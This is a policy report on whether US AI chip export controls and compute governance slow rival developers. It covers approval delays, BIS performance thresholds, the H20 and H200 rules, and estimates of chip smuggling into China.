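# Export controls and compute governance as limits on unconstrained AI competitors

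## Why approval costs time, and why chips are the proposed remedy

Export controls on AI chips are national rules that require a seller to get a government license before shipping certain advanced processors, or the machines that make them, to certain countries. They are one form of compute governance, which uses computing power as a means of regulating AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) recounts that the United States imposed its main restrictions on AI chip sales to China in October 2022, chiefly to slow a geopolitical rival's technological and military progress. The controls may also help AI developers that must get the consent of outside parties before they train, release or correct a system. While these developers wait, rivals with no such duty can catch up or pull ahead, but they may gain less ground if they cannot get enough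 chips.

In a hypothetical case, developer A has finished a model but needs approval from three parties before releasing it: a government agency, an outside safety evaluator and the regulator of an allied country. Each review takes 30 days. Developer B is 60 days behind A and needs no approval. If the three reviews happen one after another, A releases on day 90, a month after B. If they happen at the same time, A releases on day 30, a month before B. But even then, if one party asks for a change to the model, the other two may have to review it again, and any of the three can refuse approval. In this report, A is an "approval-bound developer" and B is an "unconstrained competitor".

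The month's delay hurts A because customers who need a model now will buy B's, which helps pay for B's next one. A wait before training is probably worse than an equally long wait before release, since a developer with a finished model can use it in-house to build the next. If B's model has the same dangerous flaw that the three parties were looking for in A's, their review doesn't protect the public from it. A then has a good argument for a shorter review, or none, and the government that set the rule has a reason to listen.

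If B is instead 120 days behind, A can take the slow route through all three reviews and still release a month ahead. If there is no B, the delay postpones some of A's income and makes its users wait. A control that removes or slows rivals could therefore make approval easier to tolerate.

### What approval has cost so far

Real approval delays are recent and differ considerably from the simple example. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent a letter telling Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that it needed a license to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., gave no specifics about the security concern and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. Public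 access to Fable 5 returned on June 30, after 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

OpenAI had a milder version of the same trouble that month. The government asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, 2026). OpenAI complied but complained publicly that such a process "keeps the best tools from users" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

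Four days into the shutdown, Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, forecast that the order might give a big boost to openly released models, including those of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The 18-day shutdown is a poor guide to how long a routine review would take, because one agency pulled a product that was already on the market. The agency had no standard procedure for doing so, which is Rasser's main complaint. A developer can plan for a 30-day review by starting it early, but it cannot do the same for an order that arrives unexpectedly in a letter on a Friday afternoon.

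The formal American arrangement is voluntary review rather than mandatory approval. In an executive order of June 2, 2026, President Trump called for a framework under which developers give the government access to certain frontier models before release, for up to 30 days according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). The order expressly disclaims any power to create licensing or preclearance requirements, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the resulting framework as "de facto" licensing. Trump had pulled an earlier version of the order amid concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI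 Developers*. This is some evidence that fear of rivals can weaken an approval rule in practice.

### Three kinds of unconstrained competitor

The usual worry is foreign developers, especially Chinese companies. An American approval rule does not bind a company in Hangzhou, but chip export controls directly restrict which chips it can buy.

Chinese developers also face rules, however. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) makes this point in its title, and Li (2026), in *AI's new gatekeepers*, describes the American and Chinese governments tightening control over frontier models. "Unconstrained" therefore means free of the particular approval requirement that binds the other developer. If Beijing delayed a Chinese model for as long as Washington delayed an American one, the two delays would roughly cancel out.

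Other rivals are in the same country as the developer that needs approval, but the rule doesn't cover them. They may be too small to meet its threshold, or may decline to join a voluntary scheme. The American framework is unpublished, and Conner lists which models it covers as an open question. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview that bigger companies received. These competitors buy their chips at home, so only domestic rules on compute, not export controls, could constrain them.

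Small or covert groups, such as criminals running a stolen model or hobbyists running a published one, are unlikely to take many customers from a frontier developer. But they can still defeat the purpose of approval by doing the harm it was meant to prevent. Compute controls are weakest against these groups because a single copy of a finished model runs on relatively little hardware, and Sastry and colleagues concede that finding every copy would be very hard.

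### Compute, for a newcomer

Compute means computing power and the chips that supply it. Developers use it for training models and for running them, which is called inference. In training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) as the model works through an enormous body of data, until its outputs improve. In inference, the weights stay fixed and the model responds to requests. One training run takes far more compute than one response, but popular models answer so many requests that inference uses more compute overall. Amazon's cloud division once estimated that inference made up 90% of its workload, a figure Sastry and colleagues cite. A developer short of chips therefore has trouble both building a large model and serving it to many customers.

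The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that it takes. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, separate this from FLOPS, the number of such operations that hardware can do each second. (To avoid confusion, the speed appears below as FLOP per second.) Dividing one by the other gives the shortest time a run could take:

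time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip)

Training time depends heavily on the number of chips available. Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and a peak speed of 2 × 10^20 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*). At that speed, it would take just under six days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, the size at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to notify the government. A group with 1,000 of the same chips would need more than three years. Both times are underestimates, since chips never hold their peak speed for a whole run. The compute behind notable models had been doubling about every six months when Sastry and colleagues wrote. At that rate, it would grow more than sixtyfold before the smaller group finished.

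The chips also have to exchange intermediate results throughout training, which requires very fast links between them, so developers have mostly put them in one place. Pilz and colleagues expect this to change somewhat, because a single site can run short of electricity and companies may split a training run between several.

Chips differ in speed, so a simple count is a poor measure of computing power. The H100-equivalent (H100e) instead measures a collection of chips by the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, that would have the same peak 8-bit speed. By this measure, the capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. It rose from about 80,000 H100e in that month to 760,000 in late May 2026, when a Meta site was the largest. Epoch AI projected that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee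 would reach 1.1 million in July, and by November Epoch AI's *AI chips* described it as the world's largest. Epoch AI projects 3.7 million for a Meta site at the start of 2028.

The capacity a rival must match therefore keeps growing. A data center that matched the world record in August 2024 would have about 7% of the capacity projected for Colossus 2. Money is also an obstacle, with or without export controls. Pilz and colleagues put the hardware cost of the original Colossus at $7 billion and its power draw at 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households use. Some would-be competitors would drop out because of cost alone, and the controls should not get credit for their absence.

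### Why governments reach for chips

An AI system also depends on data, algorithms and skilled people, and a government could try to restrict any of these. Sastry and colleagues, who included researchers at OpenAI and several universities and institutes, argue that four properties make compute the easiest to govern. They rated it against the other inputs and against the trained model.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
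|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are judgments by people making a case for compute governance, but the reasons behind them are mostly physical.

Compute is *detectable* because a frontier cluster fills buildings the size of several football fields and needs heavy cooling and its own large power supply. Satellites can spot most such sites but not what the machines inside are doing, and most large data centers hold ordinary servers. A regulator therefore needs the operator's cooperation to learn that a training run is under way. An owner could also hide a site underground, though Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer built that way.

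Computing power is *excludable* because whoever holds a chip can disconnect anyone else from it, and two users cannot have the same computing time. A published algorithm, by contrast, is available to everyone. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. But excluding someone from computing power requires knowing who the user is, and many developers rent chips over a network from a company that owns them. An export rule that covers only hardware shipments does not restrict these rentals.

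Compute is *quantifiable* because an official can count chips and read their speed, memory and bandwidth off a specification. This lets a government write a rule as a number. But better algorithms get more capability from the same number of FLOP, so a fixed threshold corresponds to more capability over time. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want compute limits strict enough to pause frontier training worldwide, accept that experts would have to keep revising those limits.

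The last property, a *concentrated supply chain*, does most of the work for export controls.

### The chip supply chain

Design, the first step in making an AI chip, is probably the weakest bottleneck in the supply chain. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-center graphics processors (GPUs), the most common kind of AI chip, according to the 2021–2023 figures that Sastry and colleagues used. That share excludes chips such as Google's TPUs, which are now a large business. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped enough of them to match the computing power of about 2 million Nvidia H100s.

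Nvidia owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For the most advanced chips, that foundry has nearly always been TSMC in Taiwan. In 2020, TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for advanced chips (the "10-nanometer" generation and newer), and Samsung had the rest.

TSMC in turn relies on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them. They took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some analysts think a foundry could make high-end chips without them, though much less efficiently.

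The finished processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit in the same package and supply the processor with data. Without enough HBM, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. The main suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The packaged chips go into servers in data centers, and a few large cloud companies rent much of that computing capacity to AI developers.

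A government with influence over one of these links can affect everything downstream of it. A Chinese foundry makes fewer good chips if it can't get lithography machines, and a Chinese cloud company's customers train smaller models if the company can't get finished chips. New entrants cannot quickly replace the lost supply, because each link takes years to copy. The restrictions also give the target country a strong reason to start copying, which Sastry and colleagues list among the risks of the whole approach.

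### Two tests

None of this establishes that the controls help an approval-bound developer. A control can target a real bottleneck without slowing that developer's closest rival. The two tests in the following sections are whether a control reduces the number of developers able to compete at the frontier, and whether it lengthens the capability lag of those that remain, meaning the time a rival takes to reach a level the leader has already reached.

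A control can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose it drives ten weak companies out of the field but leaves one strong rival, B, still two months behind A. A spends three months on reviews, so it still loses to B. A control that removed no companies but put B six months behind would help A much more. The lag must also be measured against A, the developer that needs approval, so a chip shortage that slowed everyone equally would not help it.

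## What the US chip rules restrict

Whether export controls remove or slow the rivals of an approval-bound developer depends first on which chips those rivals can legally buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, sets performance thresholds and requires a license to ship China any chip that exceeds them. BIS also announces how it will treat license applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses nearly all of them, while under "case-by-case review" an applicant has a real chance of approval. BIS can therefore open or close the Chinese market to a chip without changing the thresholds.

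### The performance test

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can do each second, in trillions. The TPP formula multiplies this by 2 because each step consists of two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers involved. Chip makers usually publish total operations per second, which already counts both operations, so in practice TPP is that speed (in trillions) times the bit length.

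Most AI chips are about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so the two formats usually give the same TPP. When they differ, the rules use the higher figure. Nvidia also advertises speeds that assume the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zeros, but TPP excludes those speeds.

Nvidia rates its A100, a chip from 2020, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold of 4,800. The H100 performs 989 trillion, for a TPP of 15,824. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs 148 trillion, for a TPP of 2,368.

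With only a TPP limit, a seller could split one powerful chip into several weaker ones and let the customer wire them together. Since October 2023 there has been a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimeters

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and only silicon made with fairly advanced processes counts toward the area. A data-center chip is in the most restricted class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. For chips in the class just below, the exporter must at least notify BIS before shipping to China, and BIS can then require a license. This lower class covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

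A chip with a TPP of 4,700 can be sold without paperwork only if its density is below 1.6, which takes more than 2,900 square millimeters of silicon. That is over three times the largest single die that current lithography machines can print, so the practical TPP ceiling is just under 2,400. Nvidia's H20, with a TPP of 2,368, also needed a die larger than 740 square millimeters to keep its density below 3.2. Nvidia used the H100's 814-square-millimeter die with most of its processing power disabled, and the H20 passed both tests.

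| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | Above the October 2023 thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2.0 | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3.35 | Yes |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 4.8 | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 | No |

### Why the H20 was still useful

Neither measure includes memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read data from its memory. Bandwidth matters a great deal for running models, and the H20 has more of it than the H100.

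A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip must read the model's weights for each token. For a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, this reading takes about 17.5 milliseconds on an H20 and 21 on an H100. The arithmetic for each token takes about half a millisecond on the H20 and less than a tenth of a millisecond on the H100. With a single user, both chips therefore spend nearly all their time reading memory, and the H20 is slightly faster.

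Operators improve on this by reading the weights once and using them for many users' requests. The arithmetic then adds up. On these figures it becomes the bottleneck at roughly 37 simultaneous requests on the H20 and 300 on the H100, so a busy service gets more out of an H100. (This leaves out the memory traffic from each user's own conversation, which favors the H20 when conversations are long.)

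Training a large model from scratch is mostly arithmetic, and a developer needs nearly seven H20s to match one H100 at that work, plus the extra electricity and networking. The H20 therefore made it expensive for a Chinese developer to train a bigger model but not especially hard to serve an existing one. This distinction has weakened because in many newer training methods, a model writes a huge number of trial answers and learns from the good ones, and the H20 is well suited to writing them.

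### Equipment, memory and foreign factories

BIS also restricts chipmaking equipment, because a threshold for finished chips would achieve little if Chinese factories could make equivalent ones. Since October 2022, suppliers have needed a license to send US-controlled tools to Chinese plants that make advanced chips, meaning logic chips of the "16/14-nanometer" generation or better and the denser kinds of working memory and flash storage. Americans also need a license to help such plants. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and in 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments restricted exports of some less advanced tools.

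Spare parts matter almost as much as new machines. Companies asked for an exemption to repair equipment already in China, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) refused because parts are so important for keeping the machines running.

The limits on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) date from December 2024. They apply to memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, which included every HBM stack then in production. A Chinese chip designer could no longer freely buy stacks from South Korea and package them with its own processor. But the limits did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could still ship H20s, each with 96 gigabytes of HBM, to China.

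Most of these goods never pass through the United States, so the *foreign direct product rule* extends US law to shipments that start abroad, such as one from TSMC in Taiwan directly to Shanghai. The rule covers a foreign-made chip if it exceeds the thresholds and its maker used certain American technology or software, or a plant with essential equipment derived from them. All the leading chip factories use American tools, so the rule covers practically every advanced AI chip in the world.

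Companies warned the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the rule's long reach would encourage foreign manufacturers to stop using American technology in their factories. BIS replied that it would watch for this, but declined to narrow the rule. It has since extended the rule to shipments to any country, and kept that scope when it revised the regulations in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

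The Entity List restricts sales to particular organizations, including many that the US government links to the Chinese military. Selling to a listed company may require a license even for ordinary goods that unlisted companies can buy without one. For 28 entries connected with supercomputing, the rule also covers foreign-made goods. Sales to other buyers need a license too if the goods will go into something the listed company makes or has ordered.

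Listed companies can easily evade the restrictions by setting up a new subsidiary. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to prevent this by automatically covering companies at least half owned by listed ones. Within weeks, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) put the change on hold as part of a trade truce with Beijing.

A broader test for advanced AI chips is based on where the buyer is headquartered. Wherever the chips are going, a seller needs a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. Selling to a ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia therefore requires a license, just as selling to ByteDance in Beijing does. But under this test, a seller doesn't need a license to supply a Malaysian company that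 rents the chips to ByteDance, and until November 2026 no rule directly addressed that arrangement.

### How the rules changed

The October 2022 controls were meant to slow China's development of advanced weapons and surveillance systems, including those built with AI models trained on American chips. At first, a chip needed a license only if it both reached the 4,800 threshold and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had the processing power of the A100 and H100 but slower links to other chips. Chinese developers could buy them legally for about a year.

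In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link-speed condition and added performance density, which ended sales of both chips. It also introduced the headquarters test and required licenses for many more countries, since chips might reach China through them. Exporters had asked for more time to adapt to such changes. BIS answered that delaying the 2022 rule by six months would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile the equipment the rule restricted.

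The December 2024 package targeted China's own chip industry. Besides limiting HBM, it restricted 24 types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 entries to the Entity List.

A month later, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world. It divided countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, faced few limits.
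- Most other countries, including India, Singapore and Switzerland, could each import a total of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, with higher limits for data-center operators that met security conditions.
- Macau and the arms-embargoed countries stayed under a presumption of denial.

According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted security conditions. It also restricted exports of some model weights.

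Exporters were to start complying with most of the AI Diffusion Rule on May 15, 2025, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it "in the future", according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Industry and several allied governments had objected to the rule. But its text stayed in the regulations, and the law firm Pillsbury pointed out that companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a rule to rescind parts of it for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS did not formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*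 (2026), which also introduced controls on renting chips to Chinese companies.

The long interval left some exporters unsure whether the headquarters test still applied to the most powerful chips. The Diffusion Rule had moved the test for those chips to a different part of the regulations, and BIS had stopped enforcing that rule. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that the test had applied all along. Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips abroad without licenses before then, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), though Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a gap. It is unclear how many chips, if any, were sold this way.

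H20 policy changed even faster. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed an export license for the H20 and any chip with similar memory or link speeds, because the chips might end up in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July, the administration said it would grant the licenses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, and also argued that selling China second-rate chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. By then Beijing was discouraging companies from buying the chip, and few bought it.

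### The H200 rule

Trump went much further after meeting Xi Jinping in late 2025, saying he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the H100's full processing power and more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The H200 easily qualifies for case-by-case review and AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies at about 20,900 TPP, but Nvidia's Blackwell B200 is over the limit at about 36,000.

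An exporter must meet a number of conditions:

- The sale must not delay orders from US customers or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them.
- The total TPP sent to China and Macau must not exceed 50% of what the exporter has shipped to US customers of the same product since its launch.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than declared.
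- The exporter must list the remote users it expects in China, Russia and several other countries, and no military user may have access.
- If the buyer rents out computing power, nobody may pass on weights trained on the chips to users whom the license application didn't name, unless BIS agrees.

Taken literally, the last condition would stop a Chinese developer from openly publishing a model that it had trained on rented H200s. It is hard to see how BIS would enforce this. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), Tang and Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, make the same complaint about the customer checks in general. They point out that buyers can redirect chips once they are in China and that shell companies can hide who uses them. The laboratory test is more reliable, but it only shows what a chip can do, not who ends up with it.

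The testing requirement also helps the government collect a 25% tariff on chips made in Taiwan, which must enter the United States first because the relaxed policy applies only to exports from there. The policy also applies only to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial for the same chip that the company might get approval to install in Beijing.

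Tang and Tran cite researchers who estimated that the 50% cap would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips they expected Chinese factories to produce in 2026. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so this would be nearly a million H100-equivalents, more than the world's largest AI data center had in May 2026. If the chips were split among many buyers, no single cluster would be that large, but they would still add a great deal to Chinese developers' computing power.

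### What Nvidia sold and what Beijing let in

Much less than this has reached mainland China. The US government approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, each for up to about 100,000 chips. The first deliveries under Chinese import licenses did not come until August, and Beijing required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

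In the three months to October 25, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200. In November it said it had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 per chip, the sales come to about 80,000 chips. They were about 2% of the $107.6 billion Nvidia took in from data-center products that quarter, so the company can afford to lose them.

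AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. This figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of any plausible price. Either most of the payments fall in other quarters, or the stockpile is smaller than reported. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips.

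Beijing also restricts H200 imports because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese processors. Tang and Tran cite reports that it made some import approvals conditional on domestic chips making up 70% of a company's purchases. By July, officials were reportedly willing to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, for training only, and wanted companies to run their models on domestic hardware.

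Judging by prices, the shortage is real. AsiaOne reported that at the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with export rules, at a total list price of over $35 billion. As with the H20, buyers who couldn't get the best chip ordered large numbers of a legal one.

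### What the reversals cost

Exported chips work for years, and tightening a control stops only further deliveries, so relaxing it for a few months can have a lasting effect. In December 2024, more than a year after BIS banned sales of the H800 to China, DeepSeek released the model that made it famous, which it had trained on H800s. If Beijing had let in a million H200s during 2026, Nvidia's halt in November would have made little difference to what Chinese developers could train in 2027.

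A one-off chip purchase loses its importance fairly quickly at the frontier. The capacity of the largest AI data center is doubling every seven months, so a cluster that matches the record today will have one-eighth of the record capacity in 21 months. A brief relaxation of the export controls might reduce a Chinese developer's capability lag for a year or two, but the developer could keep up for good only if the sales continued.

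Uncertainty hurts Chinese developers too. A company can't sensibly design a data center around H200s if Washington or Beijing may stop the supply halfway through construction. But the uncertainty has also strengthened the case for Chinese chips. One argument for selling the H200 was that it would keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware, but Tang and Tran saw no sign that the sales were changing Beijing's plans to replace that hardware. They expected China to use the imports until its own factories could take over. If they're right, alternating between sales and bans may be worse for the United States than sticking with either policy, because China gets some of the chips and still has reason to build its own.

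Tang and Tran say part of the trouble is that the US government has never made clear whether it wants to cap China's AI capability, slow its growth or just influence the conditions under which it grows. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster see more consistency and say the controls have expanded since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". That describes the rules on equipment and overseas buyers fairly well, but it fits the rules on chips less well. The most powerful chip that a Chinese company could realistically hope to buy from Nvidia had a TPP of 15,824 in early 2023 (the H800), 2,368 in 2024, almost nothing in the spring of 2025 and 15,824 again in 2026.

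The legal process makes such swings easy. BIS can change its export rules without advance notice or public comment, and it restricted the H20 with a private letter. It can therefore close a gap in the rules before buyers stockpile, but a president can just as quickly offer chips in a trade negotiation. An act of Congress would be harder to reverse but slower to adapt to a new chip.

A legislature that made each release wait three months for approval would want some assurance that foreign rivals will still be more than three months behind several years from now. The chip rules can't provide much assurance, since they have changed direction repeatedly since April 2025. American policy also doesn't cause all of China's current chip shortage. If the reports from Hong Kong are right, Beijing could add as many as 600,000 H100-equivalents to its developers' supply by approving imports that Washington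 has already allowed.

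## Chip smuggling and its scale

Export licensing doesn't constrain buyers who can get the chips without a license. Smugglers have been taking restricted Nvidia chips into China since at least 2023, and the most detailed public estimate is that they had supplied about a third of the country's AI computing power by the end of 2025. That estimate depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling has gone undetected.

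### How the chips reach China

Most known cases involve *diversion*, which means sending a controlled chip to a buyer or country other than the one declared. Typically, a company outside China buys servers, and the company or a broker then ships them to China. The original seller may be deceived or complicit. Once the chips arrive, dealers can sell them fairly openly because Chinese law doesn't forbid trade in chips under US export controls.

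Some of this trade shows up in public records. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes, most of them with ties to the government and the defense industry, bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. These quantities are small, but C4ADS counted only chips that the records mentioned explicitly. According to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, several Chinese resellers also offer to supply restricted chips to Russia.

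In 2023, IAPS's *AI chip smuggling into China* considered the more worrying possibility that a few front companies would pose as cloud providers and buy large quantities directly from Nvidia or server makers. The two biggest cases to emerge since each involve very large purchases by a single company.

### Supermicro and Megaspeed

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, a California company that builds AI servers, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors allege that from about October 2023, the three arranged sales to a company that had no use for so many servers, and that brokers then moved most of the servers to China.

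Sun pleaded guilty on October 8 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case (Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three.

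Sun's plea is strong evidence of a conspiracy, but it doesn't establish how many chips reached China. The $2.5 billion is the value of everything prosecutors say went to the intermediary. They specifically allege that $510 million worth of servers reached China, all in April and May 2025.

The evidence against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is weaker. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to the Department of Justice (2026). That month, American and Singaporean officials inspected its premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but it mentioned no charges against the company in its statement of November 17, 2026.

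Much of the suspicion about Megaspeed comes from about 50,000 Nvidia processors that are unaccounted for. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000, at a cost of $4.6 billion, while Nvidia had cataloged equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The rest could be in China, but they could also be in storage or at a site that Nvidia missed. C4ADS found that some of Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. This doesn't prove smuggling either, since a company with Chinese owners might just be renting out its chips from Malaysia.

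Court cases have involved far smaller quantities. A plea deal in the case of the company Hao Global, for example, supports a figure of 1,776 chips.

### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much computing power smugglers had physically moved into China by the end of 2025. It starts from a list of publicly alleged cases, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The H100e figure is higher because many of the chips were Nvidia's newer B200s, which each count as more than two H100s. The Supermicro case accounts for about 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed for about 111,000, together about nine-tenths of the total. If Megaspeed diverted nothing, the total would drop to 171,000 H100e.

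Epoch AI then uses two models to get from the known cases to a total for all smuggling.

The *diversion model* follows chips as they leave the legitimate supply chain. It first reduces the list, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. For Supermicro, it assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers arrived, and for Megaspeed, between none and all of the 50,000 missing chips. It takes off roughly another 20% for inaccurate reporting. Finally, it allows for cases that nobody has discovered:

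total smuggled = quantity in known cases ÷ detection rate

The detection rate is the share of all smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI assumes a median of about 25%, based partly on estimates that 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud is detected. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat smuggler can also expose earlier shipments. But Epoch is very unsure of the rate, and gives a range of 10% to 80% in the main text (10% to 60% in a footnote).

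In a rough calculation, the midpoint assumptions give about 106,000 H100e for Supermicro and 56,000 for Megaspeed. Adding 30,000 for the smaller cases and cutting the total by 20% leaves about 153,000.

| Assumed detection rate | Total if all 282,000 alleged H100e arrived | Total if 153,000 arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 1,128,000 | 612,000 |
| 80% | 353,000 | 191,000 |

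The same cases imply eight times as much smuggling at a 10% detection rate as at 80%. The right-hand column is close to the results of Epoch AI's full diversion model, which had a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the model's uncertainty therefore probably comes from the detection rate.

A 25% detection rate means undiscovered smuggling is three times as large as everything on the list. Since two operations dominate the list, this would require either several more of that size or a great many small ones. Big operations are presumably easier to notice, so applying one rate to all cases may exaggerate the total. But the alleged Supermicro scheme began more than two years before prosecutors announced charges, so investigators could be working on others of similar size now.

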